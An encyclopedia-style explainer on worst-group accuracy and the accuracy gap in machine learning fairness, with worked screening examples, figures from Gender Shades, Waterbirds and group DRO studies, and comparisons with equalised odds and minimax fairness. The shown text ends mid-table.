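# Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap compared with other group fairness measures

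## Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy gap and the terms they rest on

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any one group of people or inputs. The accuracy gap is the difference between its highest and lowest group accuracies. Researchers and auditors use both to check whether a model that does well on average also does well for groups whose results the average can hide, such as darker-skinned women in a face-analysis system or speakers of a minority dialect in a text predictor. Both are group fairness measures, which compare a statistic of a model's behaviour across groups and differ in the statistic they use.

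Both measures use accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right. Accuracy is easy to compute and explain, but it doesn't distinguish between missing a real case and raising a false alarm. This causes most of the problems with both measures.

### From a score to group accuracy

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative, usually in two steps. The model gives each case a score, often an estimated probability that the case is positive, and a threshold then turns the score into a decision. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, describe a parole tool that classes an offender as "high risk" when the estimated probability of arrest is above 0.50. Moving the threshold changes the decisions without changing the model, so accuracy depends on both the model and the threshold. The threshold in use, together with the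 true positive and true negative rates it produces, is called the operating point. In the parole example, rearrest is the positive outcome because the tool is meant to predict it, so "positive" does not imply approval.

Setting the decisions against the truth gives four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are actual positives that the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are actual positives that it misses. False positives (FP) are actual negatives that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are actual negatives that it passes. With n for the total, the usual rates are:

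- base rate = (TP + FN) / n
- true positive rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- true negative rate = TN / (TN + FP)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / n

These measures have different denominators. The true positive rate is a share of the people who are actually positive, and the true negative rate is a share of those who are actually negative. Accuracy is a share of everyone, while precision is a share of the people the model has flagged. Precision therefore matches the position of anyone using the tool, such as a parole board, which sees the prediction long before the outcome.

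To compare groups, an evaluator picks an attribute (sex, age band, image background), divides the test set by it, and fills in one confusion matrix per group. Writing acc(g) for the accuracy computed from the matrix of group g:

- worst-group accuracy = the minimum of acc(g) over all groups
- accuracy gap = the maximum of acc(g) minus the minimum of acc(g)

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) gives formulas for the same two quantities. It uses loss, where higher is worse, so the worst-group value is a maximum rather than the minimum used for accuracy. Some studies combine the attribute with the true label to form attribute-label groups, such as "waterbird on land". This finer division can lower the minimum accuracy but never raise it.

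One identity explains a good deal of what follows. Within any group,

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × true negative rate.

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of two rates, and the group's own base rate sets the weights.

### A screening example

Suppose a clinic uses the same model to screen two groups for a disease. The test set has 1,000 people from each group. Half of group A and a tenth of group B have the disease.

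| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual positives | 500 | 100 |
| True positives | 450 | 35 |
| False negatives | 50 | 65 |
| False positives | 150 | 135 |
| True negatives | 350 | 765 |
| Base rate | 50% | 10% |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| True positive rate (recall) | 90% | 35% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 65% |
| True negative rate | 70% | 85% |
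| False positive rate | 30% | 15% |
| Share of the group flagged | 60% | 17% |
| Precision | 75% | 20.6% |
| Share of negative predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 92.2% |

The model is 80% accurate for both groups, so worst-group accuracy is 80% and the accuracy gap is zero. Neither measure reflects that the model detects nine in ten sick people in group A but about one in three in group B.

The accuracies match because the model makes 200 mistakes in each group. It also misses similar numbers of sick people, but these are 50 out of 500 in group A and 65 out of 100 in group B. In the weighted average, group A's accuracy is half of 90% plus half of 70%. Group B's is a tenth of 35% plus nine tenths of 85%, so its poor detection rate has little effect on its accuracy.

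Other measures give different results on the same table. Equalised odds requires every attribute group to have the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, measures departures from equalised odds by the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates, which is 55 points here. Precision differs between groups by more than 54 points. Calibration within groups means that, among members of a group given score s, a share s are positive. Checking it requires scores, and the table contains only decisions.

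### Where the measures came from

The best-known accuracy gap comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial products that classify a face as female or male. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The test set contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen to balance sex and skin type better than existing benchmarks did.

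| System | Overall accuracy | Darker-skinned women (worst group) | Best group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 79.2% | 100% | 20.8 points |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 65.5% | 99.3% | 33.8 points |
| IBM | 87.9% | 65.3% | 99.7% | 34.4 points |

Dividing the portraits by sex alone gave gaps of 8.1 to 20.6 points, and dividing them by skin type alone gave gaps of 11.8 to 19.2 points. Buolamwini and Gebru argued that a company could see overall accuracy near 90% and conclude that its product was ready for everyone.

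The paper labels these figures "positive predictive value", another name for precision, and says it follows the practice of the US standards institute NIST, but the arithmetic shows that they are group accuracies. Face++ has an error rate of 21.3% on 566 women and 0.7% on 704 men. That makes about 125 mistakes, or 9.9% of 1,270 faces, consistent with the reported overall error of 10.0%. The same counts imply that about 445 of the 450 faces that Face++ labelled female were women. This is a precision of 98.9%, the figure in the column headed "true positive rate", so the two headings seem to be swapped. The gaps are still sound, but sex is also the label that the products predict, so these are attribute-label groups, and the accuracy for darker-skinned women is a recall.

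Worst-group performance came out of work on how to train models. Standard training, or ERM (short for empirical risk minimisation), looks for the model with the lowest average error, and a small group contributes little to an average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, called the result representation disparity: low loss overall, high loss in some small group. Their target was the worst-case risk,

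R_max = the maximum over groups k of R_k,

where R_k is the expected loss in group k. Loss is the penalty that training minimises, and it need not be accuracy. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, however, R_k is the group's error rate and R_max is one minus worst-group accuracy.

Hashimoto and colleagues gave a philosophical and a practical reason for caring about the maximum. Philosophically, they treated predictive accuracy as a resource to share out and used John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off group fares. Practically, people tend to stop using a service that works poorly for them, so the next round of training data includes fewer of them and the next model serves them even worse. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, standard training at first served both about equally well, but one group usually began to shrink, and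 after about 300 rounds accuracy for that group fell rapidly. A robust training method kept accuracy at about 80%.

Nobody in this setting knows who belongs to which group or how many groups there are, so an engineer cannot measure R_max directly. The robust method instead minimises an upper bound on it, which is the highest average loss across all distributions of cases within a set distance of the observed one. The paper warns against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss cases it protects may not come from historically disadvantaged demographic groups.

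Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used worst-group accuracy as a benchmark score in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They assumed that the group of every training example is known, and reported each model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst-performing group. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, where the task is to predict celebrities' hair colour and blond men are the rare group. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its rare groups are sentence pairs that contain a negation word such as "never" but don't contradict each other.

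Standard training reached average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracies were 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. Sagawa and colleagues use "gap" to mean average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, which is 37.3 points on Waterbirds. This differs from the gap between the best and worst groups.

They also preferred the minimum for a reason unrelated to justice. The proportions of the groups may change between training and use, which is called subpopulation shift. Accuracy on the new population is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the mixture of groups. A Waterbirds model with 97.3% average accuracy could drop to 60.0% if every case came from its worst group. This lower bound holds only if the distribution of cases within each group stays the same.

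The corresponding fairness criterion is "overall accuracy equality", which Berk and colleagues define as equal (TP + TN) / n in every protected group and credit to a 2016 paper by Richard Berk. A model meets it exactly when its accuracy gap is zero. Berk and colleagues wrote that the criterion is "not commonly used" because it does not separate accuracy on positives from accuracy on negatives.

### Methods that the measures compare

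Four approaches recur whenever researchers use these measures to rank ways of building a classifier:

- Standard training (ERM) minimises average error without regard to groups.
- Group reweighting gives examples from rare groups more influence. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues tested, every group is equally likely to supply the next training example, so waterbirds on land, 1.2% of the Waterbirds images, make up a quarter of what the model sees.
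- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps adjusting the weights during training, giving more to whichever group currently has the highest loss.
- Group-specific thresholds leave the trained model alone and apply a different cut-off to the scores of each attribute group.

### Why accuracy by group caught on

Berk and colleagues were writing about criminal justice, where the harm done by each kind of error is central. In machine learning, it is more usual to rely on accuracy. Gardner and colleagues compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, in more than 340,000 configurations, and based both the worst-group figure and the gap on accuracy. They chose it because practitioners already use it widely, its meaning is plain, and rescaling a model's scores does not affect it. The last property matters because different kinds of model can produce scores on quite different scales, and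 accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls.

Accuracy is also attractive because evaluators don't have to choose weights for different errors. An evaluator who wants to count a missed disease as worse than a false alarm has to say how much worse, and defend the figure. Berk and colleagues use opposite ratios as illustrations. In the preprint (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), true positives might be twice as desirable as true negatives, and in the published article the ratio is reversed. Accuracy weights both errors equally, which is itself a choice of weights. The two groups in the screening example come out equal only because of that choice. If a missed case counts five times as much as a false alarm, group A's weighted error total is 400 and group B's is 460. With the ratio reversed, the totals are 800 for A and 740 for B.

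Accuracy is also defined the same way for any number of classes. With three classes there are six kinds of error, and measures built on true and false positives need a rate for each class or a rule for combining the rates. Each of the six groups in MultiNLI has one true label and three possible predictions. Worst-group accuracy reduces the resulting 18 counts to one number.

Worst-group accuracy is a single number, which makes it easy to rank models on a benchmark. After tuning all three training methods, Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 63.7% for standard training, 88.0% for group reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI the figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%, so reweighting did not help there. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) still uses Waterbirds with the same four groups, but removes all waterbirds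 on land from the training data.

The same calculations are also used for groups that are not demographic. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examines reward models, which score a language model's candidate answers to guide its training. Each item in the paper's safety test pairs a safe response with an unsafe one, and the reward model is right if it scores the safe one higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The 1,183 pairs fall into five categories of risk, which serve as the groups.

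The model ArmoRM-8B was right on 84.8% of pairs overall, ranging from 76.4% in its worst category to 90.5% in its best. Eurus-RM-7B was right on 84.0% overall, ranging from 76.4% to 92.0%. Both models did worst on discrimination, the smallest category, with 161 pairs. They have the same worst-category accuracy, but Eurus-RM-7B does worse on the accuracy gap, at 15.6 points against 14.1, only because it is more accurate in its best category.

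A larger gap in the same study is a reason for caution about what a gap measures. On a test of ethical judgement, the reward model INF-ORM-70B scored 97.7% on questions about virtue and 42.1% on questions about utilitarianism, a gap of more than 55 points. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt on the utilitarianism questions to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard version of those questions rose from 41.7% to 69.3%. The wording of the test therefore accounted for about half of the apparent weakness.

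## How the definition of groups changes what worst-group accuracy measures

Worst-group accuracy depends on how the evaluator divides the test set into groups. Fairness studies usually group people by an attribute alone, such as gender, while studies of spurious correlation group examples by attribute and label together. A spurious correlation links an attribute to the label in the training data but does not hold elsewhere, as when waterbirds nearly always appear over water. Sagawa and colleagues used attribute-label groups, and recent work such as *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) still does. Both fields call their measure "worst-group accuracy", and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) treats the spurious-correlation version as a possible measure of fairness. The two versions can give very different figures for the same model.

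### From group accuracy to true positive and true negative rates

Take one attribute group, a, and a binary label. The attribute-label group "a and actually positive" contains only true positives and false negatives. The group "a and actually negative" contains only true negatives and false positives. Their accuracies are therefore

- acc(a, positive) = TP / (TP + FN) = the true positive rate of a
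- acc(a, negative) = TN / (TN + FP) = the true negative rate of a

Worst-group accuracy over attribute-label groups is the lowest of all these rates. The base rate no longer affects it, because each group has only one true label. In the screening example, the four rates are 90%, 70%, 35% and 85%, so worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 35% and the accuracy gap rises from zero to 55 points. With more than two classes, the accuracy of each attribute-label group is the recall of one class within one attribute group.

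A count of errors shows how far apart the two versions can be. A group with accuracy acc gets a share 1 − acc of its cases wrong, and at worst all those errors fall on one subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share s of the group, its accuracy is at least

1 − (1 − acc) / s,

or zero if that figure is negative. Sick people are half of group A, so 80% accuracy guarantees that the model detects at least 60% of them. In group B they are a tenth, and the guarantee disappears. A model that missed all 100 sick people in group B and raised 100 false alarms would still be 80% accurate.

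Attribute-label groups are also directly linked to equalised odds. Sick people in group A and sick people in group B share a label, so the difference between their accuracies is the difference in true positive rate. For healthy people, it is the difference in true negative rate. If every attribute-label group has accuracy of at least m, these rates all lie between m and 1, so no two can differ by more than 1 − m. The tuned group DRO model with 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds therefore has an equalised odds gap of at most 8.6 points. Worst-group accuracy does not limit the gap in this way when groups are defined by attribute alone, as the screening example shows.

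Satisfying equalised odds doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy. A model that guesses by coin flip has true and false positive rates of 50% in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds, but its worst-group accuracy is only 50%.

The accuracy gap matches equalised odds less closely, because when groups are defined by attribute and label, it also compares people with different labels. Suppose a test detects 60% of sick people and clears 95% of healthy people in both attribute groups. The equalised odds gap is zero, but the accuracy gap across the four attribute-label groups is 35 points, entirely because the test is better at recognising healthy people than sick ones.

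### Waterbirds under both definitions

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues took birds from a collection that labels each photograph by species, and classed seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and everything else as landbirds. The backgrounds they pasted in show ocean, lake or forest. In the training set 95% of each type of bird received the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes:

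| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, unlike the training set, half the landbirds and half the waterbirds appear on each background, which gives the rare combinations enough images to measure. To report average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so birds on matching backgrounds have 95% of the weight in the average. An accuracy of 60% among waterbirds on land would lower the average by less than half a point, so standard training could have a high average even with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

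*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used the same images with the other definition, grouping the birds by background alone. Standard training reached 84.2% accuracy on the worse background, with an accuracy gap of 2.9 points. The model's equalised odds score was only 66.5 out of 100, even though the accuracy figures make the background look unimportant.

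The paper's appendix defines that score as 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds, where the difference is calculated within each class and then averaged over the classes. A score of 66.5% means an average difference of 33.5 points. The equalised odds gap is the larger of the two classes' differences, so it must be at least 33.5 points.

The published figures allow a closer estimate. Both backgrounds have the same mix of birds in the test set, and the smaller class, waterbirds, makes up 22.2% of it. Let W be the difference for waterbirds and L the difference for landbirds. They average 33.5 points, so they add up to about 66.9. If both types did better on the same background, the accuracy gap would be at least 22.2% of 66.9, or almost 15 points, far above the 2.9 reported. The differences must therefore run in opposite directions, which gives two conditions:

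- W + L = 66.9
- 0.222 × W − 0.778 × L lies between −2.9 and 2.9

W is therefore 49 to 55 points, and L is 12 to 18 points. This means the model recognises at most 51% of waterbirds on one of the backgrounds, presumably land.

The accuracy gap between backgrounds is small because opposite differences for the two types of bird cancel out. A model that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land and on landbirds over water, so each background contains one easy type of bird and one hard type. Landbirds are 3.5 times as common as waterbirds in the test set, so a difference of about 15 points for landbirds offsets one of about 52 points for waterbirds. The 60.0% and 84.2% figures come from different networks trained in separate studies, but the cancellation follows from the benchmark's own results.

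Tan and colleagues advise caution in using Waterbirds to test fairness. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on it, but few did so on the datasets with demographic groups. They suspect that a model's dependence on image backgrounds is easier to remove than a disparity between groups of people.

### Merged groups and intersections

Worst-group accuracy sets a lower limit on accuracy only for the groups the evaluator defines, so merging groups can hide a failure, just as ignoring the label can. CivilComments, a common benchmark of online comments labelled as toxic or not, can be grouped in more than one way. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a coarse version for one comparison. It forms four groups by combining the toxicity label with whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, including male, female, Black, white,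 Christian and Muslim. Keeping the identities separate would make sixteen groups of comments that mention an identity. If a model labelled harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, the coarse version would average those errors with the model's results on harmless comments about men.

Dividing by several attributes separately has a similar weakness. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave an example with two races and two genders in equal numbers. Their classifier labels all Black men and white women positive and everyone else negative. It therefore labels half of each gender and half of each race positive, but within the four combinations of race and gender the share is either 100% or 0%. Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering and found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

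They also considered a true label that is positive for a random half of every group. Working out the accuracies for that case gives an odd result:

| | Labelled positive | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men, all women, all Black people or all white people | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Black men | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| White women | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
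| Black women | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| White men | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy is 50% in every row, so the accuracy gap is zero even between intersections of race and gender. Worst-group accuracy falls to 0% only if the evaluator defines groups by race, gender and true label together.

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examined a model that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. It compared false negative rates, the share of students who passed but were predicted to fail. The rate was 1.0% for white students and 2.6% for all others, and 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men. Across combinations of race and gender, it ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men. Black women had a rate of 3.9%, well above the 1.5% for white men, although women overall had a lower rate than men. If groups are defined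 by attribute and label, the lowest group accuracy among students who passed is 97.4% using race, 98.3% using gender and 93.5% using both.

Crossing the attributes does not explain all of that fall. The comparison by race alone puts Black, Hispanic and Asian students in one category, and the combined comparison separates them. Splitting that category would probably have produced some of the extra disparity even without gender. The combined groups are also smaller, which makes their rates noisier.

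An evaluator can't solve the problem by checking every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that one subgroup of any imperfect classifier consists of exactly the people it gets wrong, so worst-group accuracy over all subgroups is always 0% and therefore uninformative. They propose checking the groups that simple rules on protected attributes can describe, such as every combination of race, gender and age band. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The data needed to estimate a rate for all of them grows much more slowly, but finding the worst violation without going through the whole list is computationally hard in the worst case. Ordinary learning algorithms can often do it in practice. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for the search on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers with roughly equal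 false positive rates across every group that a linear rule on those attributes could define.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

All these comparisons need a record of who belongs to which group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that in medicine the relevant groups often become clear only after a model is in use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, these groups changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infection.

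Gourabathina and colleagues proved a limit on what group DRO can do when its list of groups is incomplete. For at least one group in any population, leaving that group off the list has one of two results:

- Standard training already minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups, so group DRO has nothing to improve.
- Some model that minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups has a higher loss on the omitted group than standard training has.

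Suppose there are two groups, and group DRO is given only group 2 and finds a model with a lower loss on that group than standard training does. Standard training gives the lowest possible average loss over both groups, so the new model's average cannot be lower. Its loss on group 1 must therefore be higher.

The theorem guarantees that such a group exists, but other omitted groups may not suffer, and a partly wrong list can still help a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA. They withheld the attribute that matters, whether the person is male, and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO reached a worst accuracy of 78.9% on the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right attribute and 37.8% for standard training. But lipstick is a close stand-in for sex in photographs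 of celebrities, and an omitted group may have no such stand-in.

Another approach is to estimate the groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) start with a model pretrained on many tables of data. They use its internal representation of each training case to sort the cases of each class into clusters, and treat every pairing of class and cluster as a group for group DRO. These are attribute-label groups with an inferred attribute. In their simulation, two large groups supplied 90% of the training data and two small groups supplied the rest. Without any adaptation, the model's mean accuracy over the four groups was about 66%, and its worst-group accuracy was about 31%. Training with the estimated groups reduced this difference, but Kim and colleagues needed the true groups in the test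 data to measure the improvement. A cluster may not match a group of people anyone is worried about, so estimated groups are more useful for training a model than for auditing one.

### Choosing groups for training

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, found that when an audit reveals a gap between two groups, training with those groups often fails to close it and can make matters worse. They started with a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex had not helped. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which were not equally common in men and women.

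Alloula and colleagues reproduced this structure in four datasets of digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments. Each has a binary label and two binary attributes. One attribute is a shortcut, such as a pacemaker in the X-ray, which matches the label in 87.5% of training cases but only half of test cases. The other, such as the patient's sex, is not itself linked to the label, but the shortcut matches the label in 95% of training cases with one value of that attribute and 80% of those with the other.

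On validation data with the same skew, accuracy differed between the two values of the second attribute by 2.9 to 11.6 points across the four datasets. The gap between values of the shortcut attribute was smaller in every dataset, at 0.5 to 5.8 points, so an auditor who ranked attributes by their accuracy gaps would have misidentified the second attribute as the shortcut each time.

The team then trained models with four mitigation methods, including group DRO and resampling, and up to 15 ways of drawing the groups. Grouping by the second attribute reduced overall performance on the test data in 10 of 16 experiments. The results below are for accuracy across the second attribute, averaged over group DRO and resampling:

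| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, second attribute and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training with groups defined by the shortcut and the label helped the groups of the second attribute more than training with those groups themselves. The gain of more than seven points in worst-group accuracy is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about two points. The losses of about one point are within that variation, so this table alone is weak evidence that training with the wrong groups does harm. The drop in overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments is stronger evidence.

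This pattern arises because resampling makes every group equally common in training. The two values of the second attribute were already equally common, as were positives and negatives within each, so balancing those groups changes nothing and the shortcut still works 87.5% of the time. Dividing by shortcut and label puts the cases where the shortcut fails into their own groups. Balancing then raises them from 12.5% of the training data to 50%, and the shortcut stops being useful. Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test distribution, and this closeness correlated strongly with test performance (0.73 to 0.97). They suggest that useless groups sometimes did harm because the mitigation methods are slightly worse than standard training when the data are the same.

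Neither splitting the useful groups further nor mislabelling a tenth of the cases made much difference. The harder problem is knowing which attribute is the shortcut. Alloula and colleagues knew because they had built it in, and they studied only this kind of bias. They advise developers to look for the cause of a gap before choosing groups for training, and to keep measuring the gap across the groups they were originally worried about.

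## What the minimum and the gap each reward

Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap can favour different models even when evaluators agree on the groups. Suppose a team is choosing among three models to serve two groups of equal size.

| | 90/70 model | 70/68 model | 95/76 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group 1 | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy, group 2 | 70% | 68% | 76% |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 69% | 85.5% |
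| **Worst-group accuracy** | 70% | 68% | **76%** |
| **Accuracy gap** | 20 points | **2 points** | 19 points |

The 70/68 model has by far the smallest gap, so a team that ranked the models by gap alone would deploy it, even though it is the least accurate for both groups. The 95/76 model is the most accurate for both groups and so has the highest worst-group accuracy, but its gap is almost as large as that of the 90/70 model.

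The accuracy gap shrinks by a point whenever the worse-served group gains a point or the better-served group loses one. Worst-group accuracy rises only when the worse-served group gains. Improving accuracy for the better-served group leaves worst-group accuracy unchanged and widens the gap.

### Versions of the gap

Researchers use "gap" for several different quantities:

- the highest group accuracy minus the lowest
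- average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, as in the Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues
- the difference between two groups named in advance, such as men and women
- a ratio, either of the lowest accuracy to the highest or of the highest error rate to the lowest

With two groups, the first three are closely related. The named pair is the only pair, and average minus worst equals the gap multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population. For the 95/76 model, average minus worst is 9.5 points if the groups are equal in size and 18.8 points if the better-served group is 99% of the population.

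With three groups, the versions can rank models in opposite orders:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, large group (80% of people) | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy, small group 1 (10%) | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy, small group 2 (10%) | 70% | 70% |
| Highest minus lowest | 20 points | 25 points |
| Average minus worst | 18 points | 10.5 points |
| Large group minus small group 2 | 20 points | 10 points |
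| Highest error rate ÷ lowest | 3 | 6 |

Both models have a worst-group accuracy of 70%. Model P does better on the difference between highest and lowest accuracy and on the ratio of error rates, while model Q does better on the other two measures. Q does better on those two because its accuracy for the large group is ten points lower than P's, which brings the average closer to the minimum.

Differences and ratios can also disagree when there are only two groups. The accuracy difference is 20 points for the 90/70 model and 19 for the 95/76 model, and the ratio of accuracies is slightly closer to one for the second model. But the ratio of error rates worsens from 3 to 4.8, because errors fall by half in the more accurate group and by only a fifth in the other.

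When an outcome is rare, a ratio can reveal a disparity that a difference hides. *FairLens* (Khazaie, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images in hiring, legal and healthcare settings. The rates at which demographic groups received adverse labels differed little in absolute terms, but where such labels were rare, one group could receive them several times as often as another. For example, rates of 1% and 4% differ by only three percentage points but by a factor of four.

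Khazaie also found that a small gap can come from a model that treats every group badly. The weakest model inferred things such as illness or threat from a face on 99% of the questions that the image could not answer. With two groups of equal size, a failure rate that high allows a gap of at most two percentage points.

### The minimum as a worst case over populations

The lower bound that worst-group accuracy sets under subpopulation shift follows from a short derivation. Let e_g be the error rate in group g and β_g the group's share of the population, so that the shares add up to one. The overall error rate is

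β_1 e_1 + β_2 e_2 + … + β_m e_m.

This is linear in the shares. Moving one percentage point of the population from group h to group g changes the overall error rate by a hundredth of e_g − e_h. If anyone is outside the group with the highest error rate, moving them into it cannot reduce the overall error. The worst possible mixture therefore consists entirely of that group:

the maximum over all mixtures β of Σ β_g e_g = the maximum over groups of e_g.

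The gap is similarly the width of the range that accuracy can take as the mixture varies, from the lowest group accuracy to the highest. The 70/68 model is very stable, since its accuracy stays between 68% and 70% for any mixture, but the 95/76 model's accuracy never falls below 76%. Average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy is the most that accuracy can fall from its present level when only the mixture changes.

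The equation also explains how group DRO works. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes its aim as finding the model with the lowest loss under the worst mixture. Using a mixture lets training adjust the group weights gradually instead of switching abruptly from one worst group to another. At each step, the algorithm draws an example from a group and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and updates the model to reduce the weighted loss.

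A population made up only of the worst-served group is often unrealistic. A model that scores 82% and 78% has a higher minimum than the 95/76 model, but it is more accurate overall only if the worse-served group makes up more than 87% of the population. If that group's share cannot exceed 20%, the 95/76 model is at least 91.2% accurate and the 82/78 model at least 81.2%. Jo and colleagues note that a developer who expects the group proportions to stay near those in training could consider only nearby mixtures. They don't do so themselves, because research on spurious correlations usually assumes that nobody knows the future proportions.

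This objection is weaker when fairness is the reason for using the minimum. The worse-served group gains two points from the 82/78 model, and that gain matters to its members even if the population never changes.

### Minimax fairness

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, combined the worst-group criterion with Pareto optimality. One model dominates another if it has a lower loss for at least one group and a higher loss for none. In the opening example, the 95/76 model dominates both of the others. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, and a minimax Pareto fair model has the lowest worst-group loss on this front.

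With two groups, moving along the front towards the worse-served group raises the minimum and narrows the gap, because any gain for one group there lowers the other's accuracy. This holds until the two accuracies are equal or the front ends. With three groups, the measures can again rank models differently. Suppose one model has accuracies of 90%, 75% and 70%, and another has 84%, 82% and 67%. Neither dominates the other. The second has a smaller gap (17 points instead of 20) but a lower minimum.

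Martinez and colleagues also proved that requiring equal error rates never helps any group, compared with a minimax model from the same class of models. Suppose some model has the same error rate e in every group. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group error rate available, so none of its groups has an error rate above e. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that one can therefore build the best equal-error model by taking a minimax model and adding errors to the groups with lower error rates.

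Diana and colleagues find the minimax model through a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator starts by weighting each group by its size. In every round, the learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator then increases the weights of groups with high error. The final classifier uses a randomly chosen model from these rounds for each prediction. With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring worst-group error within ε of the best possible. For four groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds. The guarantee requires the learner to solve each weighted problem exactly, which is possible for linear regression but generally not for classification error.

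They compared this method with one that equalises error rates, using arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending. Both used the same kind of underlying classifier and protected both groups defined by race and groups defined by sex. Group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% under the minimax model and from 38% to 39% under the equalised model. Equalising cut the gap from about three percentage points to about one, but made every group at least five points less accurate. Adding errors only to the better-served groups should in principle have equalised the rates at about 32.5%, so some of this loss probably comes from the equalising algorithm rather than from equality itself.

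A second comparison better isolates the harm done by equalising error. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Compared with the other solution, the equalised model had the same error in spring and summer but higher error in winter and autumn, which rose to the level of the worst-served seasons.

Martinez and colleagues tested their method by predicting whether patients would die, using hospital notes from intensive care. They formed eight attribute-label groups from age, ethnicity and outcome, each containing between 0.4% and 57% of the patients. "Equalised" below means a further step adjusted the predictions to bring the group accuracies together.

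| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
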